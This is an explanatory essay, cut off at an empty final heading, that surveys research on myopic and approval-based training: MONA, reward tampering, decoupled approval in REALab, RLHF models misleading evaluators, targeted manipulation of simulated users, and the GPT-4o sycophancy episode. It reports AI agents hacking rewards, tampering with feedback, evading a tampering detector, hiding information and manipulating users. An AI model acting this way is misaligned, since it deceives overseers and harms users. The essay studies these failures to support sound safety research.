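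How far ahead a household robot looks is mainly a question of convenience. With a very capable agent, it also affects whether people can stay in control. An agent that can find routes its trainer never thought of can also find high-reward strategies that she would reject if she understood them. If the agent considers only her next judgement, it has a reason to follow a long plan only when she can see why each step is good.

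### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a training method for language models and other agents, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Designers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the behaviour and changing the reward, but this fails if they can't recognise what is wrong.

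Farquhar and colleagues focus on *multi-step* reward hacking, where an agent needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. For example, an agent might disable an alarm and then steal something. A flattering answer that wins a high rating by itself is a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent.

A MONA agent in state s chooses the action a with the highest value of

rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a)

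Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The agent is myopic because the sum leaves out later rewards, but the overseer considers the future when she sets rᴬ. Without rᴵ, this is essentially Arthur's rule. Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's 2014 essay as having a similar aim, and cite Knox and Stone's work on discounting for the finding that designers can use human feedback myopically.

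Their Theorem 3.1 concerns *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. When an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the present state and reward and over all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one only over the present state, rᴵ and rᴬ, because later rewards are not part of what it maximises. In the theft example, the agent gains nothing from disabling the alarm unless the overseer approves of that step. But it still has an incentive to mislead her about the present step, since that would raise rᴬ.

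### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and it worked in two steps:

1. It wrote ten tests for the program it was about to write, each with an input and the correct output. Another language model scored them from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the whole problem.
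2. It wrote the program and received a score from 0 to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passed.

This gives the agent a way to cheat. If the task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers, the agent can choose ten test inputs that are all prime. Each test is correct, but a program that always answers "yes" would pass them all.

Both methods used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the score the program later earned from them. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. The ordinary agents learned to write tests that all had the same output, earned high scores, and then did badly on a separate set of good tests they had never seen. The MONA agents earned lower scores during training but wrote programs that did better on the hidden tests. They also tried easy tests during training,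 but did not learn to rely on them because easy tests brought no extra reward at the first step.

The experiment is a clean comparison, but the setting is artificial. Gemini could already solve these problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected how it learned. The task also had only two steps, the fewest in which a multi-step hack can occur.

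To study longer plans, they used a small grid in which an agent has to push a block into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each block that falls in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a block falling in. But there are two blocks, so the agent can push one in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. This earns 2 instead of 1, so it is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

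Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval for each action from a policy that did the task as intended. With this approval, a MONA agent pushed in one block and left the camera alone, while agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block it. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the myopic agent did the task less reliably. An agent that looked a few steps ahead could still do well, and its horizon was too short for it to gain from blocking the camera. Designers may therefore be able to make up for imperfect approval by letting an agent look a few steps ahead, if they know how many steps a hack would take. However, the approval in this experiment came from someone who already knew a good policy, and an overseer of a very capable agent often won't.

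In a third environment, where language models processed simulated loan applications, ordinary agents learned to pass on forbidden information in a hidden form, while MONA agents did not.

### Approval has to come before the outcome

An overseer might try to improve her approval by waiting to see how an action turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested an automatic version of this in the loan environment. After each first step, a fixed copy of a model finished the task, and the result became the approval for that step. The agent still considered only its next reward, but that reward now included the later outcome, so the hacking returned. The agent learned to hide information in its first step that would influence the fixed model.

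They therefore recommend that the overseer judge whether an action looks like a good idea without seeing what it leads to. In the safest version, she approves of an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. This is very restrictive, since it is often easier to recognise a good plan than to carry it out. They expect it will usually be better for her to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching it do so. She could ask a research team or a prediction market for help, but then she has to trust them not to reward a hack that they have noticed and she has not. Running the rest of the task in a simulator gives up more of the protection, and letting the agent finish the task in the real world and rating the result gives up all of it.

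This rule conflicts with some practices in both older lines of work. Deep TAMER's trainers usually rated a throw after seeing how many pins fell, so they were partly rewarding outcomes. That did no harm in Bowling, where the goal is to knock down pins. Christiano allowed his hypothetical overseer to use hindsight, and he suggested rating a decision to cross a bridge partly by its results. An overseer who knows the result can give more accurate ratings, but if the result only looks good because the agent has deceived her, she will reward the deception.

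### The cost of looking only one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, almost by definition. Their example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert observers at first took the move for a mistake and recognized its brilliance only after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. In Go, missing such a move would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward only roughly measures what people want, a move that nobody understands might be brilliant, or it might exploit an error in the reward.

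The researchers who proposed MONA think a MONA agent could still far surpass people, since an overseer can approve of steps she could not have thought of herself. The agent's performance also depends on how much it can do in one step. Smaller steps are easier to judge, and a very long step could contain an entire reward hack, so designers have to make each step small enough that the agent can't do serious damage within it.

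In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training existing systems with MONA. They thought the systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss of performance, and that developers should first put more effort into detecting reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where a developer could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust its monitoring to find them. Training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor may teach it to avoid detection. The case against using MONA therefore becomes weaker as systems become more capable and people use them for higher-stakes tasks.

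### A myopic objective may not produce a myopic agent

Theorem 3.1 describes what the training rewards, but an agent may end up wanting other things too. Short-sighted training can also produce behaviour that extends over many steps. Language models, for example, write coherent paragraphs even though their basic training is only to predict the next word or part of a word. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the agent will behave. They cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that an agent might learn to pursue its own aims even under myopic training. If developers give a model a lasting character, for instance, it might plan a reward hack because that suits the character, even though no step of its training encouraged the plan.

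The training process can also reward foresight without its designers noticing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows this with a simple test in which one action earned less immediately but improved the rewards at the next step. A learner with γ at 0 should ignore that later benefit. But when an outer program repeatedly compared a group of learners and copied the most successful, the learners sometimes came to choose the action with the delayed benefit, because those that chose it had scored higher over time. Ordinary Q-learning sometimes led to the same choice. Moving the learners between copies of the environment could prevent this, because a learner then did not benefit from its own earlier actions.

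The same thing could happen with MONA. Suppose a company trains ten MONA agents on the programming problems and keeps the one whose programs pass the largest share of the tests it wrote. Some agents will write slightly easier tests than others by chance, and the company will tend to choose one of those agents, even though none had an incentive to write easy tests. To avoid this, the company would have to choose the agent another way, such as by hidden tests or the overseer's rating of each step.

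## Whether the agent can interfere with its feedback

Safety researchers call it *tampering* when an agent changes its feedback by acting on whatever produces or carries it. A myopic agent, which looks only one step ahead, has no reason to spend ten steps reaching the machine that records its ratings. But myopia doesn't protect against tampering if a single action would reach the machine and raise the next rating.

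The researchers who ran the interactive-learning experiments had little need to worry about the agent interfering with its feedback. A Tetris agent chose where to put a piece, and no placement could press the trainer's button or change the number it sent. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe this as the *secure feedback assumption*, which holds that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one. They expect it to fail in many important uses of reinforcement learning, especially where people give the feedback, because the agent can affect those people. In their example, a personal assistant program that learns from its user's satisfaction gets the user to depend on addictive games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. The ratings go up, although the user might never have agreed to this at the start.

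### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what idealised agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a *delusion box* between the world and the agent. At every step the agent can program the box to change what it observes. Since its reward is part of what it observes, a reward maximiser sets the box to show the highest reward, 1, for ever.

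The agent need not be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1 every time. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds

1 / (2 − r̄)

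When r̄ is 0.5, this is about 67 per cent. An agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by its observations also uses the box, as does one that tries to predict its observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because the box would hide the more complicated world behind it.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because a change to the code would end its rewards of 1. They present these results as arguments rather than rigorous theorems, and no real computer could run such agents. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry on the idea, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

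The delusion box represents many kinds of interference. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them by which part of the process the agent changes. An agent trained from human comparisons could rewrite the reward model's code, influence the people whose answers train the model, or alter the information the model receives about the world. The paper excludes cases where an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without changing the process behind it. It says an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if the agent can cause it and the event would raise the agent's observed reward. Tampering often meets both conditions, so an agent can have a reason to tamper without being hostile to its designers.

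Everitt and Hutter's group thought that the agents of the time mostly couldn't tamper seriously with their reward. They mentioned social media algorithms as a possible exception, because these are hypothesized to influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms are meant to show people useful content, they already tamper with their reward.

### When no agent can learn

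An agent that knows its feedback might be wrong could try to work out the true reward instead of trusting the reward it observes. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that this fails if there are no limits on how the feedback can be wrong.

Their example is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Suppose the robot divides its time between the kitchen, where it observes a reward of 0, and the shower, where it observes a reward of 1. These readings may be correct, or they may be reversed, with true rewards of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. The robot behaves the same way in both cases because its observations are the same. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower, its average true reward per step is x if the readings are correct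 and 1 − x if they are reversed. In at least one of these cases, it receives no more than half the reward it could have had.

The general proof works in the same way. For every possible world, there is a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption keeps the observed rewards the same. No policy can do well in both. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for someone who knew the true rewards. If every reward function and every corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

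Some limit on corruption is therefore necessary, but limiting the number of corrupt states may not be enough. Everitt and Krakovna's group built otherwise easy environments in which at most two states could give false rewards, and an agent that tried to infer the true rewards could still do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states at risk of corruption, it could end up with 1 per cent of the available reward. The agent learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so if the reward it observes there is false, it has no other evidence to reveal the error.

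The remedy is to let the robot learn about the shower from somewhere else. If it asks a person in the kitchen how good showering is, a short circuit in the shower can't change the answer. *Decoupled* reinforcement learning is the 2017 paper's name for methods that give an agent information about states other than the one it is in. If at most q states corrupt what the agent observes there, it can learn the true reward of a state by asking about it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. With one corrupt state, three are enough, because at least two of the answers will be correct.

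*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested occasional careful human evaluation, which is one way to meet this condition if the agent receives the evaluation back in the laboratory. But the condition assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it asks for feedback. Meeting the condition does not help if the person misjudges showering wherever the robot asks her, or if the robot has permanently changed her mind.

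When an agent cannot get such information, Everitt and Krakovna's group suggest that it optimise less hard. The agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and high true rewards are common, it loses no more than about 6 per cent of the achievable reward. This works because only a few of the many high rewards are then false, whereas an agent that always seeks the highest reward may go straight to the short circuit.

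### Why the time of the rating matters

In TAMER and COACH, a trainer rates an action after the agent takes it. By then, the action may have changed the button, the connection to the computer, or the trainer. For example, an agent that holds down the "good" button receives positive feedback for doing so.

An action cannot interfere with its own rating if the rating is given before the action is taken. Christiano's concrete design from the previous decade uses this order for the actions it reviews. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the agent sends its supervisor a description of every action, receives a score, and only then acts. This order protects the rating only from the proposed action's direct effects. An earlier action might still have altered the supervisor, and the proposal itself might mislead her. Rating every action in advance is also impractical for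 a person. A COACH robot, for example, acts every 33 milliseconds.

Uesato and colleagues call their solution *decoupled approval*. It gets a similar benefit without making the agent wait, by asking for a rating of an action chosen separately from the one it takes. At each step:

1. The agent observes the state s and draws an action, a, from its policy.
2. It draws a second action, the query k, from the same policy. The two draws are independent, like two rolls of the same die, so they sometimes match.
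3. It carries out a, and the world moves to a new state, s′.
4. The supervisor rates k as something to do in state s. Her true rating is δ(s,k).
5. The agent receives a rating that its action may have corrupted, and uses it to make k more or less likely in future.

Ordinary approval training follows the same steps with k equal to a. The 2017 proposal decoupled feedback more completely by letting the agent learn about states chosen at random. In decoupled approval, queries are always about the current state, which should require fewer ratings because they all concern states the agent meets.

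### How the false praise cancels

Since no method can withstand every possible corruption, Uesato and colleagues assume a simple kind. Each state adds some fixed amount to whatever rating the agent receives there, regardless of which action the rating is about. The rating it observes is

d = δ(s,k) + c(s′)

where c(s′) is the amount added in the new state. An agent that presses a button to add points to its score fits this description. The agent then updates its policy by the rule

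Δθ = α × d × ∇π(s,k) / π(s,k)

This is COACH's update with the query in place of the action taken. The agent's action determines c(s′), but the query was drawn independently, so on average the added amount pushes every possible query equally hard. These pushes cancel, as they did when a COACH trainer added 3 to all her ratings, so the average update is the same as with honest ratings.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. A useful action has a true approval of 1. A tampering action has a true approval of 0, but taking it adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives next. An ordinary approval agent rates only what it does, so it receives 1 for the useful action and 10 for tampering, and soon learns to tamper. A decoupled agent can receive four different ratings:

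| Action taken | Rating received if the query is the useful action | Rating received if the query is tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

If the agent takes each action half the time, the average rating is 6 for queries about the useful action and 5 for queries about tampering. The difference is 1, the same as between the true ratings. If it tampers 90 per cent of the time, the averages are 10 and 9. Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so it never makes tampering look better than the useful action.

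Suppose the agent uses a softmax policy, as the corridor robot did with COACH, and is equally likely to take either action. With a learning rate of 1, honest ratings raise its preference number for the useful action by an average of 0.25 per step. Decoupled approval raises it by the same average, while ordinary approval lowers it by an average of 2.25. The cancellation holds only on average, so a decoupled agent that happens to tamper and ask about tampering at the same step still receives a rating of 10 and becomes more likely to tamper. Such accidents take many steps to even out.

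In 95 of 100 simulated runs of this example, the decoupled policy-gradient agent preferred the useful action more than 80 per cent of the time. The ordinary approval agent did so in none of the runs. Uesato and colleagues then generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and four actions each, and counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80 per cent of the reward its simulated supervisor could earn. The decoupled agent succeeded on all of the problems, and the ordinary agent on 35 per cent.

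### An indirect route for tampering

Uesato and colleagues also applied the idea to Q-learning and found that choosing the query independently was not enough. Without a further correction, the agent preferred the useful action in only 15 of the 100 runs.

The same policy chooses both the action and the query, and it changes during training. When it favours tampering, the agent usually tampers and usually asks about tampering, so most questions about tampering receive 10 extra points. When it favours useful work, the agent mostly asks about useful work and gets no extra points. Tampering therefore ends up with the higher estimate over the whole of training, even though the action and query are drawn independently at any given moment.

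The correction makes each update larger when the agent was unlikely to ask that question. The policy-gradient version already does this by dividing by π(s,k). With the correction, the Q-learning agent preferred the useful action in 98 runs. Designers therefore cannot assume that an agent has no incentive to tamper just because a query cannot affect its own rating.

### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a harder task in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues had built for studying tampering. Most simulators send the agent its reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. In REALab, the reward is the distance, measured in one direction, between two blocks on the floor. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reward reading, and moving the other falsifies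 all later ones.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
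|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent received its reward directly, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. Its 6 per cent presumably comes from bumping into them, and is about the lowest rate that could be expected from the other agents.

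Most of the reduction in tampering came from myopic approval. The ordinary approval agents, which learned in the same basic way as TAMER, did not seek out blocks. If they came across one while gathering apples, they threw or carried it to raise their rating, then went back to gathering. Myopia might therefore be sufficient where the best way to do a task never brings the agent to an opportunity to tamper. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it reduced tampering to the secure agent's level, with little effect on how well the agent did the task.

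The penalty failed because the agent learned to avoid detection. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, and it detected every case when tested on an agent trained without it. They then used it to penalise a new agent and to end the episode when the network's confidence that tampering had occurred was fairly high. The new agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and went undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering in this way. The simulated supervisor in this task neither rewarded nor punished tampering.

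In a second task, where agents had to collect some objects and avoid others, standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68 per cent of episodes. Approval agents tampered in 1 to 3 per cent, with or without decoupling. Uesato and colleagues had trained the simulated supervisor to avoid tampering, using exact knowledge of when it happened. Decoupling may therefore be unnecessary if the overseer can recognise every form of tampering and disapproves of it, but an overseer of a very capable agent could not count on recognising every form.

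### What the experiments leave open

The table shows averages of two training runs per method. The approval agents' tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the gap between 18 and 6 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but two runs give little evidence of how often training might go badly wrong. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and no human gave any feedback. The agents took about 100 million steps.

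People might find decoupled ratings harder to give because they have to imagine the results of an action that the agent may not take, whereas a TAMER trainer can watch what an action does. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger decisions, such as where a robot should go instead of how much power to send to each motor. Larger decisions are easier to judge, but a single one can contain a whole sequence of tampering, which makes decoupling more important.

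The mathematical guarantee depends on tampering raising all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real situations and fails for *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise only their own rating. Suppose the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating only if that rating is about tampering. The useful action now always gets 1. If the agent tampers with probability p, queries about tampering get 10p on average. The agent therefore learns to tamper less if p starts below 10 per cent, where useful work has the higher average rating, and to tamper more if p starts above that. An ordinary approval agent compares 10 with 1 and learns to tamper whatever its starting point.

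Decoupling therefore helps even here if tampering is rare to begin with. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this protected their agents in REALab, where the assumption does not strictly hold, but they leave the proof to later work. The larger the bonus, the rarer tampering has to be at the start. If tampering adds 1,000 to its own rating, the agent has to start out tampering less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

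### Would Arthur leave Hugh's judgement alone?

These results qualify Christiano's claim in *Approval directed agents* that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's ratings. The ordinary approval agents chose the action with the highest predicted rating, and they still tampered when they could. They based their predictions on ratings received after acting, so they had learned to associate throwing a block with a high rating. Arthur would learn the same association if it were trained only on ratings of actions it had just taken.

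The 2014 design lets Hugh rate actions that Arthur did not take, so it allows decoupling but does not require it. For the claim to hold, Arthur has to learn how the actions compare under the same conditions, and decoupled approval is one way to provide that comparison. It works when flattery raises all of Hugh's ratings equally, because he then still rates honest work above flattery.

Christiano's rule gives no definite answer in the harder case, where an action would itself lead Hugh to approve of it. The calculation for self-aggrandizing actions has the same structure. An Arthur that rarely tries such an action will learn to avoid it, while one that often tries it will learn that Hugh approves.

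## Whether the human can judge well enough

An agent that looks only one step ahead and can't interfere with its ratings will still do the wrong thing if its rater prefers the wrong thing. TAMER's trainers rarely had this problem, because a volunteer can see whether a Tetris board is filling up. Christiano's overseer, Hugh, has to judge decisions that the agent, Arthur, may know far more about. Arthur acts only on what Hugh would approve of, so *Approval directed agents* relies on giving Hugh enough time and help to judge well.

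That plan has three premises. Hugh must be able to find out whatever Arthur knows that matters to the decision. The help he receives must improve his judgement each time Arthur becomes more capable. And the mistakes he still makes must do little harm once an agent is choosing actions because they get high ratings.

An example shows why the last premise is doubtful. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct program and one faulty program in ten. If a model writes 50 correct programs and 50 faulty ones, he approves 55, and about 91 per cent of those are correct. A developer might reasonably train the model on the reviewer's approvals. The model can earn approval by writing correct programs for problems it can solve, but for problems it can't solve, every approved program is a faulty one that the reviewer missed, so training can only teach the model to write more programs like those. The reviewer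 missed one faulty program in ten before training, but he may miss nearly all the faulty programs that the model still writes afterwards.

The reviewer might approve a faulty program because he lacks knowledge, perhaps of the kind of encryption it uses, or because he has only ten minutes to read ten thousand lines. The program might also mislead him by passing the tests he usually runs and failing on others. More time would let him read the whole program, but might not teach him much about encryption. Neither time nor expertise is certain to protect him from misleading work, because further training can adapt the work to any check he adds. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since training strengthens whatever he approves.

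### The robot hand

In 2017 OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, and raters who watched the video thought it was holding the object. Amodei and colleagues solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The raters knew what grasping looks like, but the video did not show them how far the hand was from the object. Watching for longer from the same angle might not have helped. The problem was easy to fix because someone noticed the trick and could work out what information the raters needed. Amodei and colleagues warned more generally that their method works only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

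### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same problem in language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method that developers adapted from the 2017 experiments. The researchers compared models before and after this training on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

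Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program, and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after training.

These people did not supply the reward during training. For the questions, the reward came from a reward model based either on people's general preferences between chatbot replies or on earlier human verdicts about arguments of this kind. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because students in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

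Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
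| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, the evaluators misjudged more than 50 per cent of the answers after the model's training, worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The evaluators put as much effort into judging the trained model. Those checking answers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, at 558 seconds against 540. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

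The short time limit probably explains many of the mistakes, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the benchmark's correct answers. It can't explain the increase after training, because the limit didn't change. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved and misled evaluators much less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

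### A model that could not see the answer

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code for the question-answering experiment cut each passage to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) during training, although the passages averaged about 5,000. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all.

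The model therefore had little chance of learning to give correct answers, and the reward models could score its arguments only on whether they sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated one of the three setups with a newer model and the full passages, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 per cent in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore explain some of the difference, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result in this setup entirely to the missing text.

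The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on the length of the model's programs may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model or repeat the human study.

The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained, even with the passage in front of them. These results are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. The experiment also reverses the situation that worries Christiano, because the evaluators could look up the answer and the model usually could not. An agent that knows more than its overseer could earn approval by being right or by seeming right, and we can't tell from these results which it would learn to do.

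### Learning which users to mislead

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied that kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already behaved safely in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and collected new conversations.

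The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky choices and politics. Within a few rounds the model began to encourage harmful wishes, hide failed bookings, leave out risks and agree with extreme opinions, all of which the simulated users rewarded.

In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible to harmful encouragement, since it is unrealistic to assume that everyone would reward it. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

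A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice earns the opposite. A model that can't tell users apart averages −0.96 by encouraging everyone and +0.96 by giving everyone sound advice, so it learns to give sound advice. A model that can tell them apart averages +1 by encouraging the susceptible users and giving everyone else sound advice. A smaller minority would reduce the model's gain and perhaps slow its learning, but harmful encouragement would still earn the most from the people in that minority.

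Cobot also adapted to individual users. Such adaptation is dangerous when a user's approval is a poor guide to what is good for them. Paid raters are less exposed to this danger because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers' instructions made them reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues also describe their setup for risky choices as unrealistic.

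### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please the user. Besides flattering people, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

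OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

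Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. One of the measures in such trials is the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the trial was unlikely to reveal where that feedback was misleading. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the checks OpenAI used to approve releases tested for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well.

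This feedback came from real users, unlike the feedback in Williams and colleagues' experiment, but the episode is weaker evidence about cause and effect. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no results for a version trained without the new reward, so we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

The users could probably tell in a moment, without special expertise, whether they liked an answer, but they could not know how following it would affect them later. For example, a user who enjoys being told to quit her job may be wrong to think the advice was good.

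### Why a short horizon does not help

Most of these problems would remain even if the model were trained to maximize only its next rating. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged one answer or program at a time, and ChatGPT's users rated individual replies. The simulated conversations about politics and personal problems lasted only one reply. In each case, a misleading answer earned an immediate reward, so these are the single-step hacks that MONA does not prevent. The model that falsely reported successful bookings also earned immediate approval, because the user couldn't see that the booking had failed.

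In the conversations about risky choices, by contrast, the model did better if its advice led the simulated user to take the risk, because the user then had a good experience and rated the model's later replies more highly. A myopic model would have had no incentive to raise those later ratings.

Williams and colleagues also tried to train models over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They thought the training was too unstable to show what a better long-horizon method would do, so this result gives little reassurance about longer horizons.

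### Knowing what the agent knows

Even an overseer who is smarter than the agent may be unable to judge its work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* illustrates this with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The agent finds one and submits part of it, and the overseer wants to reward only partial solutions that can be completed. She can solve the puzzle herself, but most of her solutions will not match the agent's entries, and she can't use those to determine whether the agent's partial solution can be completed.

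This weakens Christiano's argument about the two boxes, where Hugh had the same evidence as Arthur. Here the agent discovered the crucial evidence while working out its answer, and an overseer who sees only the answer may never find it.

The overseer could ask the agent for the complete grid. But suppose she wants pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in the pixels. If she can't detect such messages, she has to give every picture the same rating. An honest agent can't help her much, because there is no short proof that a picture contains no message. Since there may be a short proof when a picture does contain one, a commenter on the Arbital page asks how an overseer could get an agent to reveal the arguments against its own proposal.

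She might try to inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its answers, but that requires some understanding of how the agent thinks. Wen and colleagues tried this on the model trained with RLHF, using a *probe*, a small program that looks for signs of a problem in a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

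Williams and colleagues had one of their models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it often described manipulating the user for that purpose. The researchers did not conclude from this apparently deliberate deception that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not show what determines its answer.

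### Giving the overseer more help

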